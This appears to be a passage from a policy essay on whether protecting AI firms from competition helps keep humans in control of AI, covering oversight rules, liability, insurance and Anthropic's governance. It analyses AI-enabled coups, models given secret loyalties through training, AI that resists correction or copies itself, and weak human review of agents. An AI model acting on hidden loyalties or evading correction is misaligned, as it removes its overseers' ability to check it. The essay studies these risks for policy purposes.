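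This may protect better than tired reviewers could. But it means we can't tell from safety spending whether a developer is keeping people in charge. A company could become safer by its own measures while employing fewer people with the time and authority to stop a model. Anthropic has also brought in outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees. This adds people, but they examine the company's work rather than approve each action its models take.

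### Safety scores and market position

Comparing companies is another way to test the argument. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, grades developers on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got grades in the D range.

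The three companies with the strongest models therefore had the three best grades. If grades were unrelated to market position, the probability of this would be 1 in 56, so the result seems to favour the argument for shelter.

However, eight companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the three leaders have other things in common that might explain their grades. Governments and journalists watch them most closely, and they publish more of the documents that graders can assess. Good safety practices may also have helped them attract the staff and business customers that made them leaders. A lack of money doesn't explain the low grades well either, since Meta and Alibaba both have large businesses outside AI. Meta had already automated most of its risk reviews, even though it could afford to have people do them.

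The result also depends on which companies count as leaders. Korinek and Vipra's late-2024 ranking put xAI third, ahead of Anthropic, so a similar comparison at that time would have included a company with a poor safety grade among the leaders.

### Competition or something else?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a trade-off for developers between releasing models quickly and making them safe. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most efforts to manage risk remain voluntary, and the report says there is limited evidence on how well voluntary measures work. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so a company may follow its framework and still miss a dangerous ability. Despite fierce competition, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests couldn't rule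 out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On average, the experts gave a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They also ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks. Assuming that governments and companies took practical precautions, they put the chance of catastrophe below 10% for competition but not for centralised power. They seem to think that racing is easier to fix than concentrated power, which should worry anyone willing to accept more concentrated power to reduce racing. However, these opinions about the future aren't evidence of what has made companies change their safeguards.

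*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several other causes of weak safety. Besides having limited liability, a company may expect the government to rescue it, and its founders may be overconfident. Rivals can also copy its safety research without sharing the cost. A monopoly would have no rivals to copy its research, but the other causes would remain. It might even be more confident of a rescue than one company among several.

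The different causes should leave different traces.

| Possible cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Competition | A company loosens safeguards soon after a rival catches up, and tightens them when its lead grows |
| Investors | Changes cluster around funding rounds and share sales, whatever rivals are doing |
| Leadership | Companies in similar positions behave differently, and policies change when executives do |
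| Government pressure | Companies under the same law change together, including those with a comfortable lead |
| Incidents | A company tightens safeguards after its own models misbehave, with no change in its market position |

Competition explains only part of this record. Anthropic attributes its February rewrite to competition, but also to politics and technical difficulty. Incidents explain its summer pause better than any change in its lead does. Government pressure accounts for some of what OpenAI publishes. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its May 2026 governance framework explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic announced a six-week delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Pressure from investors would normally discourage such an announcement, unless Anthropic thought shareholders would see caution as good for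 business.

To isolate the effect of competition, we would need a case in which a company's lead changed for a reason unrelated to safety. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 nearly provided one. With a major rival's best models unavailable for 18 days, OpenAI could have tested its next model for longer without losing its position. But the government had also asked OpenAI to limit that model's release, so we can't tell whether the weaker competition or the government's request slowed the release. If developers published how many days and staff hours they spent testing each model, researchers could compare those figures with rivals' release dates to see whether developers test less when a competitor gets close.

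## Who holds power when a few firms do the overseeing?

Suppose a long lead did make an AI company more careful, as Anthropic promises in its policy. The company would keep its reviewers and delay its riskiest models. Humans would still control AI, but only a few people would hold that control, and nobody outside the company would have chosen them. The central objection to shelter is that a policy meant to keep AI under human control could succeed and still leave almost everyone without a say in how companies use it.

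### Control by whom?

The objection is easier to assess if we separate three questions:

- Is any person in control, in the sense of being able to check and stop the AI?
- Whose interests does that person serve?
- Who can remove that person?

Human oversight, as defined at the start, requires only that a person control the AI. A dictator whose AI obeys every order fully meets that definition. A well-meaning founder who runs a dominant AI company might serve the public's interests, but if nobody can remove the founder, that lasts only until the founder's intentions change or the founder hands over to someone worse.

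Competing lenders without reviewers have the opposite problem, since shareholders can replace the managers but nobody checks the loan decisions.

### How market power could become political power

The most familiar way for a firm to gain power is through money. Korinek and Vipra warn that as AI does more of the economy's work, a concentrated market for AI models could concentrate economic and political power far beyond the AI industry. Suppose a dominant supplier keeps 20 cents of every dollar spent on AI as rent. In a $30 trillion economy, if AI spending is 1% of the total, the rent is $60 billion a year. If it is 30%, the rent is $1.8 trillion, and just 1% of that would give the supplier $18 billion a year to spend on lobbying, campaigns and media companies. The supplier might also capture its regulators, as critics of licensing fear.

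AI could also remove a non-financial check on power. Leaders, even dictators, have so far needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence by doing the work of officials, soldiers and a company's own staff.

If an illegal plan needs the cooperation of 50 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that all 50 go along is about 8%. If AI does 45 of the jobs and obeys, only five people have to cooperate, and the chance rises to about 77%.

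Developers could train AI to refuse such orders too. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, so 45 copies don't provide 45 separate chances of a refusal. If a leader can retrain the model or find a wording of the order that it doesn't refuse, all 45 may comply.

Staff at AI companies already act as a check of this kind. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), the November 2026 report that AI companies' strongest models might be unsafe to release drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. If most of a company's researchers were AI systems, far fewer people could speak to a reporter.

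Davidson and colleagues describe two ways AI could become loyal to an individual. An institution might openly build its AI workforce to obey its leader, even when the orders are illegal. Or someone with access to training might give a model a secret loyalty. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and government agencies might install those successors without suspecting anything. Few people outside the leading developers have the expertise to detect this.

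A few people might also have exclusive access to the most capable systems. When a company withholds a dangerous model from the public as a precaution, fewer people can misuse it, but the company's leaders may then have a tool that nobody else can match.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the same research, argues that leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup, even in established democracies. The argument is about AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It is a forecast based on how coups work, and nobody has yet staged an AI-enabled coup.

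Finally, a temporary lead could become permanent if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one developer is three months ahead when its systems start doing research ten times as fast as people. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made as much progress as would have taken 30 months at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too, so to stay ahead for good, the leader would have to use those three months to secure its position, for example by buying up computing power, sabotaging competitors or winning a government's protection.

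### One project or several?

The most detailed comparison of concentrated and dispersed AI development is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Hadshar and Davidson examine what would change if Western efforts to build AGI were merged into a single project, as some have proposed. Such a project would probably work closely with the US government.

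| Factor | Likely effect of a single project | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | Less | How well regulation could limit racing between several projects |
| Racing with China | Unclear | Whether China would speed up in response |
| Theft of models | Unclear | Whether better defences would outweigh more serious attacks |
| Concentration of power | More | Whether good design could limit it |

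A single project would have no Western rival to race, though teams inside it might still race one another. But a merger would also end some benefits of rivalry, because competitors look for flaws in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

Pooling Western computing power in a single project might produce a bigger lead over China, which would give the project more time to pause when its AI became dangerous. But China might pool its own resources in response, and bureaucracy might slow a large project. Pausing might also be politically harder if supporters had justified the project as the way to beat China.

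Centralisation would also have mixed effects on security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect centralisation to be better at keeping models from small groups than from China, which has the skill and motive to try harder to get them.

A single AI project would probably concentrate power more than several competing projects would. With no rivals, fewer people outside the project would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project would also lose its main reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, leaving everyone else with weaker AI. And it would probably become more dependent on the government, because a president can work far more closely with one project than with five.

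A government could design the project to limit these effects, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But those limits would depend on policy, whereas competing companies have to sell their products to survive. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring its limits once it was powerful enough.

They conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but stress that they are very uncertain. They also think how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

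Forethought disputes the view that this question is moot because rising training costs will leave only one developer. It argues that two projects can survive whenever AI earns more than twice what it costs to train. If training costs $10 billion and the market is worth $25 billion, two developers can each take in $12.5 billion and make a profit.

Most forms of shelter from competition would leave several companies developing AI. If five companies hold licences, four can expose wrongdoing by the fifth. Customers would also have alternatives, as they did in June 2026, when those who lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 could still use other companies' models. The comparison with a single project is therefore a stronger argument against a regulated monopoly than against licensing or a permitted agreement among several firms.

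### Two replies in favour of fewer projects

Each extra project is another chance to make a fatal mistake. If every project has an independent 5% chance of disastrously losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one of five projects does so is about 23%. For five projects together to be as safe as one, each would need to reduce its own risk to about 1%.

Adding more projects raises the risk of an accident by less if the projects would make the same mistakes, because their failures then tend to coincide. Other projects might help contain an accident, but not if one accident is enough to end human control. The risk of a coup also grows with the number of projects, since five projects have five leaders who might attempt one, but each leader would have rivals with comparable AI.

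A second reply is that a comparison based on who holds power assumes that some person will still hold it. If developers can't keep control of very capable AI, it matters little who owned the company. Hadshar and Davidson think there is a less than 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers didn't intend). They acknowledge that many others put the chance higher, and that a higher estimate could change their conclusion.

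Suppose that centralising AI development in a single project would halve the risk of losing control to AI but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control is 8% with several projects, centralising removes four points of risk and adds five, so it makes things worse. If that risk is 30%, centralising removes 15 points and adds five, so it is better. At 10%, the total risk is the same either way.

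That calculation assumes that centralising would halve the risk. Hadshar and Davidson doubt this because they expect centralising to intensify the race with China. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is very likely could accept their account of power and still reject their conclusion, but would have to explain why one project would be much safer than several.

### Who controls Anthropic?

Who serves whom in a company, and who can remove whom, depends on how the company is organised. Anthropic had to explain its structure to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26, sets out five classes of shares.

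| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the seven co-founders, among others | 49.9% of the general vote |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

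The sale closed on November 20. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, about $94 billion in total. The shares gave them very little influence. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders generally can't affect any vote, "regardless of how they vote" (Lichtenberg, 2026).

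The seven co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2%. According to Lichtenberg, a co-founder can give away up to 98% and still have a say over the controlling share. If all seven did so, they would hold a majority of the general vote with about 0.2% of the company.

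A majority of the co-founders, four of the seven, must agree on how to use that vote. Otherwise, the Class F share follows the way the Class A votes split. The share disappears once fewer than three co-founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days, so the number needed could eventually fall to two.

The trust is the main check on them. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they could have the chief executive dismissed by choosing most of the directors. The four trustees in October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

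The trust also has limits. It has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Trustees choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), and the agreement that governs the trust was still secret in early October. One of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant then, which left its directors with three of the six filled seats, short of a majority, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

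Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the co-founders overrule the trust only if employees support them, which gives employees real power. But if AI took over much of the staff's work, fewer people would share that power, and they might be easier to persuade.

People are clearly in control of Anthropic. The law requires its directors to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose, but largely lets them decide how. Outsiders chosen by other outsiders can replace most of the board unless insiders unite against them. Customers, shareholders and voters have no direct part in that decision.

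Under this structure, Anthropic's co-founders could give up profit to keep human oversight without asking their shareholders. But Mark Zuckerberg also controls most of the votes at Meta, and Meta still automated most of its risk reviews. Control over shareholders also doesn't give a company control over its rivals. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in the filing that self-improving AI is central to its business plan and warns that the company will lose to competitors without it.

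### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should stay in charge. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had told a Harvard audience in October that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that AI will replace people as the main force running society. The Harvard Crimson reported that Ball described this as a belief about what is inevitable, not what is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). On November 18, OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), presented as a personal view.

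A week later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reason that once AI prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, more people will die if humans stay in charge. Self-driving cars are the usual example. The report also quoted Amodei saying in February that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

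Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. According to Castro, Amodei thinks AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if decisions would be more efficient without them. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wanted meaningful human supervision when AI helps to build its successors.

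Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei.

Amodei's distinction is useful, but many tasks together can amount to something like government. Deciding one loan is a task. If every bank in a country let the same AI decide its loans, that AI would largely determine which businesses could open and which families could buy a home, although no parliament had voted to give it that power. A parliament could still take it back if its members understood the system well enough to know what to change. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that people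 will soon no longer understand finance, politics or science.

A promise of human control also does not specify which humans will have it. Amodei's answer was democratic institutions, and Altman had told the United Nations Security Council in September that powerful AI needs international oversight. Either would let someone outside a company overrule it, as the American government did in June when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

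### Which danger would be easier to undo?

People who disagree about which danger is more likely may still agree that a permanent loss is worse than a temporary one. If a situation has the same chance of ending each year, the average number of years it lasts is one divided by that chance. Suppose rule by a small group has a 2% chance of ending each year, and rule by AI has a 0.1% chance. The first lasts 50 years on average and the second 1,000. If they were equally bad while they lasted, rule by a small group would be the greater worry only if it were more than 20 times as likely as rule by AI.

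These figures are invented, and the comparison depends almost entirely on them. Small groups have lost power in the past because they quarrelled, grew old, or needed soldiers and officials who eventually stopped obeying. AI might replace those soldiers and officials. If AI cut the yearly chance of such a regime ending from 2% to 0.2%, the regime would last 500 years on average, and it would be the greater worry if it were only twice as likely as rule by AI.

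Losing control to AI isn't always permanent either. A lender that dismisses its reviewers can hire new ones, and a legislature can order every lender to do so as long as enough people still know how to review a loan. It is much harder to regain control of AI that resists correction and can copy itself to other computers, and impossible if that AI kills everyone.

Commercial dominance is usually easier to undo than any of these. OpenAI's large lead in 2023 shrank within about a year as other developers caught up. A legal barrier to entry would have slowed them, though a legislature could later repeal it.

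The two dangers can also occur together. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and administration, with few people to check it. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup would leave it well placed to pursue them. Concentrating power to prevent a loss of control could therefore cause one, if the people who held that power used AI to stop depending on everyone else.

Shelter could also become harder to undo over time. If a single licensed company's AI ran the tax office, the power grid and the country's cyber defences, officials who wanted to revoke its licence would need the company's help to keep those services running while they replaced its AI.

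## Can oversight be protected without concentrating power?

A firm that pays for human oversight needs protection from competition because its rivals can avoid that cost. If every seller had to pay it, careful firms could compete in an ordinary market without cutting their reviewers, and nobody would have to choose which companies to protect.

### A charge on unchecked work

In the earlier example, AI-drafted reports cost $60 each with checking and $50 without. Suppose the government charges sellers $10 for every unchecked report. An unchecked report then also costs $60, so a firm gains nothing by dismissing its checkers. Competition keeps the price near $60, and customers buy 40 reports a day. The sheltered monopolist charged $80 and sold 20 a day.

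The charge works only while it matches the cost gap. If the cost of an unchecked report falls to $20 while a checked one still costs $60, a $10 charge raises the unchecked report only to $30, and firms with checkers lose every customer who cares mainly about price. Closing the gap would take a $40 charge.

Whether the government should raise the charge that far depends on its purpose. Economists would normally set it equal to the harm that unchecked reports do to other people. If that harm averages $10 a report, they would leave the charge alone and accept the loss of the checkers, because checking would cost $40 to prevent $10 of harm. Someone who wants people to stay in control of AI, even when that costs more than the harm it prevents, would prefer a rule that requires checking. The rule wouldn't need recalculating as costs change, but firms would gain more by breaking it as the cost gap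 between checked and unchecked reports grew.

Suppose a tenth of firms secretly evade the $10 charge. If these firms can't expand, they supply about a tenth of the market and keep an extra $10 a report. But software firms can usually expand. An evader can charge $59 and take customers until honest firms have to cheat or close, so a few evaders can undo the scheme.

To deter evasion, the penalty has to be at least

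saving from evasion ÷ chance of getting caught

If inspectors catch one evader in ten, the penalty for evading a $10 charge must be at least $100 a report to deter evasion, which is more than the customer paid. The penalty for breaking a rule that costs $40 a report to follow must be at least $400 a report. Many small firms couldn't pay that, so inspectors would need the power to close them.

### Reviewers in name only

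The EU's AI Act is the most prominent attempt to impose oversight on every firm. It is strictest on remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance, such as by their faces. The Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

The Act's oversight duty hasn't taken effect yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed it from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, according to Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also identifies a problem that the delay won't solve. The law requires people who are able to override the system, but a regulator can see only procedure, such as whether the company assigned and trained someone.

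If proper checking costs $10 a report, a reviewer who spends a tenth of the time costs $1. A firm with nominal reviewers can then produce reports for $51 each and undercut a firm whose reviewers read them, which spends $60. So even with the rule, firms can still compete by having their reviewers do less.

A good deal of evidence suggests that reviewers often fail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies require. Green adds that such policies give false reassurance and let agencies and their suppliers blame the employee at the end of the process.

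With AI agents, the problem is partly the number of approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they grew less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests. Few teams check afterwards either. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their agents did.

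Attentive reviewers can also fail to protect people. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between pairs of applicants. Some received advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality. Others received advice from a system that favoured men and Germans, and were told that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They followed the advice as readily as the first group did. Participants without AI tended to favour women, while those with the biased system tended to favour men.

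Even when the system graded one applicant two points higher, these participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they weren't just following its grades. In interviews, they said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A lender's reviewers may also put their employer first when a refused applicant deserves a loan but looks unprofitable.

Still, poor oversight can be better than none. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve each action stopped 60% of those that went beyond the agent's task. The Parliament Magazine mentions British child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a European savings bank, found that giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice didn't make the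 advice worse, and that customers were more likely to follow it. Banks therefore have a commercial reason to keep a human adviser, even one who only reassures customers.

A better rule would therefore test what reviewers achieve. Walter (2023) argues that regulators shouldn't rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm. Suppose an inspector plants 20 errors in a firm's ordinary work and requires its reviewers to catch at least 16. Reviewers who catch 90% of errors on average would pass about 96% of the time, those who catch 60% would pass about 5% of the time, and those who approve everything would never pass.

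For firms that fail, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, asking them to justify agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed with the AI. These steps take time, so they widen the cost gap between firms that review properly and firms that cheat.

### Liability

A government could instead let firms decide how to prevent harm, but make them pay for any they cause. If an unchecked report causes $10 of damage on average and courts make the seller pay all of it, liability has the same effect as the $10 charge, and no official has to estimate the damage in advance.

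Courts rarely work that well. A person who is wrongly refused a loan may never learn that the AI made a mistake, and the loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. At the other extreme, if a company with $1 billion in assets causes $100 billion in damage, it can pay only 1% of that.

The legal standard also matters. Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, while negligence makes it pay only if it took too little care. Trout notes that courts tend to judge care by comparing the company with the best practice in its industry. If competition has already led most lenders to drop their reviewers, a court may find that a lender without reviewers took enough care.

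*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists several weaknesses of the negligence and strict liability lawsuits that American law generally relies on. Only about half of the compensation reaches victims, awards for similar injuries vary widely, and few cases go to trial and set a precedent. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. If a small company carelessly builds a product on a large developer's model, victims are likely to sue the developer. This encourages developers to supervise their customers, but gives the small company less reason to hire its own reviewers.

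The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, but EU member states have until December 9, 2026, to adopt new product liability rules. Bauer explains that the new rules make companies disclose evidence and let courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

A firm could also use a contract to show that its reviewers are real. Suppose bad advice would cost a client $1,000, and the client could prove the firm's failure only half the time. The firm would have to promise $2,000 for each proven failure to cover the client's loss on average. That promise would be expensive for a firm with nominal reviewers. But it would protect only the client, and American courts generally won't enforce a payment well above the actual loss. Bauer knows of no court anywhere that has accepted preserving human expertise as a reason to enforce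 one.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a company pay in advance for accidents it couldn't afford afterwards. An insurer that would have to pay for the damage also has a reason to inspect the company, and to charge it more or refuse to cover it if it is careless.

Trout proposes requiring a few leading AI developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. They couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would share the parent's incentives and overconfidence. Trout expects much less from a broader requirement of about $100 million per company covering many kinds of everyday harm, because insurers could compete for that business without studying the risks closely.

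Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that coverage of a few hundred million dollars would cost 6% to 10% of the insured amount each year. On a $300 million policy, a developer that qualified for the 6% rate instead of the 10% rate by keeping good oversight would save $12 million a year, enough to employ 100 reviewers at $120,000 each.

Insurers would probably refuse to provide coverage above about $500 million. Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and to threaten to force insurers into a joint pool if the developers don't. American nuclear power provides a precedent. Its specialist insurer employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and bases premiums partly on what they find.

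Either arrangement would probably create a monopoly insurer. Trout considers this an advantage, because no rival could copy the insurer's safety research and undercut its prices. But if developers need insurance to operate, the insurer could shut one down by refusing to cover it. A mutual insurer would also give established developers influence over the terms offered to newcomers, so companies would hold some of the power that licensing gives to officials.

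Nobody knows whether an insurer could price these risks. Trout finds that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have recognised but can't measure precisely, and badly with those they haven't imagined, such as the September 11 attacks. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the research. Even without an accurate price, an insurer could make particular safeguards a condition of cover. The proposal wouldn't help the lender's reviewers, because wrongly refused loans aren't catastrophes.

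### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Under the framework Dean Ball wrote before he joined OpenAI, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers and audit them every year. Developers could choose whether to take part and which body to use. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm caused by people misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would still be liable if, for example, one of its models escaped from a test and defrauded people.

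Developers might choose the most lenient certifier, as New York drivers chose lenient garages. Ball responds that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove legal protection from every developer it had certified. Suppose that protection is worth $50 million a year and a lenient certifier is $5 million cheaper to satisfy. A developer should avoid that certifier if using it raises the yearly chance of losing protection by more than ten percentage points.

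The threat to revoke a certifier's licence is less convincing if that certifier covers most of the industry, because revocation would punish careful developers along with careless ones. Certifiers would also have to recruit from the companies they audit. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting the proportion who come from the industry.

Certification could weaken insurance, since an insurer has less reason to monitor a developer that nobody can sue. Ball mentions a variation that would reduce this conflict by protecting developers from lawsuits only for incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Compulsory insurance could then cover larger incidents. But the safeguards Ball lists are mostly tests, security and monitoring by developers, so a company could probably earn a certificate without having people review its AI's decisions.

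### Dividing a shelter's power

If a government shelters some firms, it can still limit how much power each one gains, for example by licensing several of them. The monopolist in the report market earns $400 a day. If two licensed firms compete as in the Cournot model, each earns $178. Three firms would earn $100 each, and five would earn $44 each. If each firm also spends $120 a day on training and managing its checkers, the market can support only two. If three firms shared a single training programme, each would pay $40 a day and all three could survive.

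Licensed firms could still favour some customers over others. Sitaraman and Narechania explain in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that regulators have often combined limits on entry with a duty to serve everyone. Such a duty needs rules on price, because a company can turn customers away by charging them too much. For AI, the duty would also need an exception for dangerous customers, and someone would have to check that the company used it honestly. A rule that keeps a company out of its customers' markets is easier to enforce, since an inspector only has to establish which businesses the company runs.

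Governments can also make a protected company share what it learns. In 1956 an antitrust settlement required AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, to license more than 7,800 patents for free and stay out of other industries. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) reports that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. AT&T had also kept inventions such as the answering machine off the market to protect its business. Governments could require an AI company to share its safety research in the same way. Sharing its best models would be riskier, because firms without oversight could use them too.

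Outside auditors can check whether a sheltered company's reviewers are doing their jobs, provided the company doesn't choose the auditors. A public authority could assign and pay them from a fee on the industry. But an audit by itself doesn't give anyone the power to change what the company does.

Public representatives on the board could provide some of that power. They would see internal warnings before outsiders did, but one or two could easily lose every vote. A veto over specific decisions, such as dismissing oversight staff, would give them more influence without letting them run the company. If a president appointed all of them, however, the veto would add to the president's power, so different institutions should make the appointments.

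An expiry date makes a firm's protection from competition easier to end, because it lapses unless legislators vote to keep it. But Klein and Leffler's argument implies that a firm certain to lose its licence next year risks nothing by dropping its reviewers now. Firms should therefore be able to renew their licences by passing tests of their oversight, but renewal can't be automatic, and new firms have to be able to apply.

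Sitaraman and Narechania also propose publicly owned cloud computing, which would compete with private providers at a set price. Auditors and smaller developers could then run large models without depending on Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The public provider could require customers to keep human oversight, but customers who objected would go to a private one. Without that requirement, cheap public computing would help firms whether or not they had human reviewers. A public provider would also give the government more control over who can use AI, so the provider's managers would need some independence from ministers.

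### Shelters and uniform duties compared

| | Who pays | Who decides | If AI's cost advantage grows | Can foreign firms undercut it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule requiring oversight | Customers, at cost | Legislators and inspectors | Firms gain more by cheating | Yes, where inspectors can't reach them |
| Charge on unchecked work | Customers, at cost | Officials who set the charge | Fails unless officials raise it | Yes, if they avoid the charge |
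| Liability, with or without insurance | Customers, and victims who can't collect | Courts and insurers | Firms drop review that costs more than it saves them | Yes, if victims can't sue them |
| Dominance, licences or permitted agreements | Customers, often with rent on top | A few companies, sometimes with officials | Owners gain more by dropping oversight, and outsiders by entering | Yes, unless the law keeps them out |
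| Regulated monopoly | Customers, at approved cost | The company and its regulator | Customers have more reason to leave | Yes, unless the law keeps them out |

In the report market, checking raises the price by $10 under a rule that applies to every firm and by $30 under a monopoly. Such a rule also lets customers choose their supplier. Officials still gain power, but mostly over how firms operate rather than which firms exist.

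Both approaches are harder to sustain when firms can save more by dropping human oversight. Firms under a rule gain more by breaking it, and a monopolist sheltered from competition gains more by dismissing its human checkers, so the monopolist probably needs a rule too. Shelter from competition gives it money for oversight that no rule requires and leaves inspectors with fewer firms to watch.

Foreign competition is the hardest test for both. The AI Act covers companies anywhere that sell AI systems in the EU, as the law firm Cooley notes, but European inspectors would struggle to check how a company abroad reviews its reports. The government could collect the charge from the buyer instead. A bank that bought unchecked reports from abroad would then owe $10 for each one, and its auditors could look for such reports. This would work much less well for individuals, since nobody audits the AI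 services they use at home.
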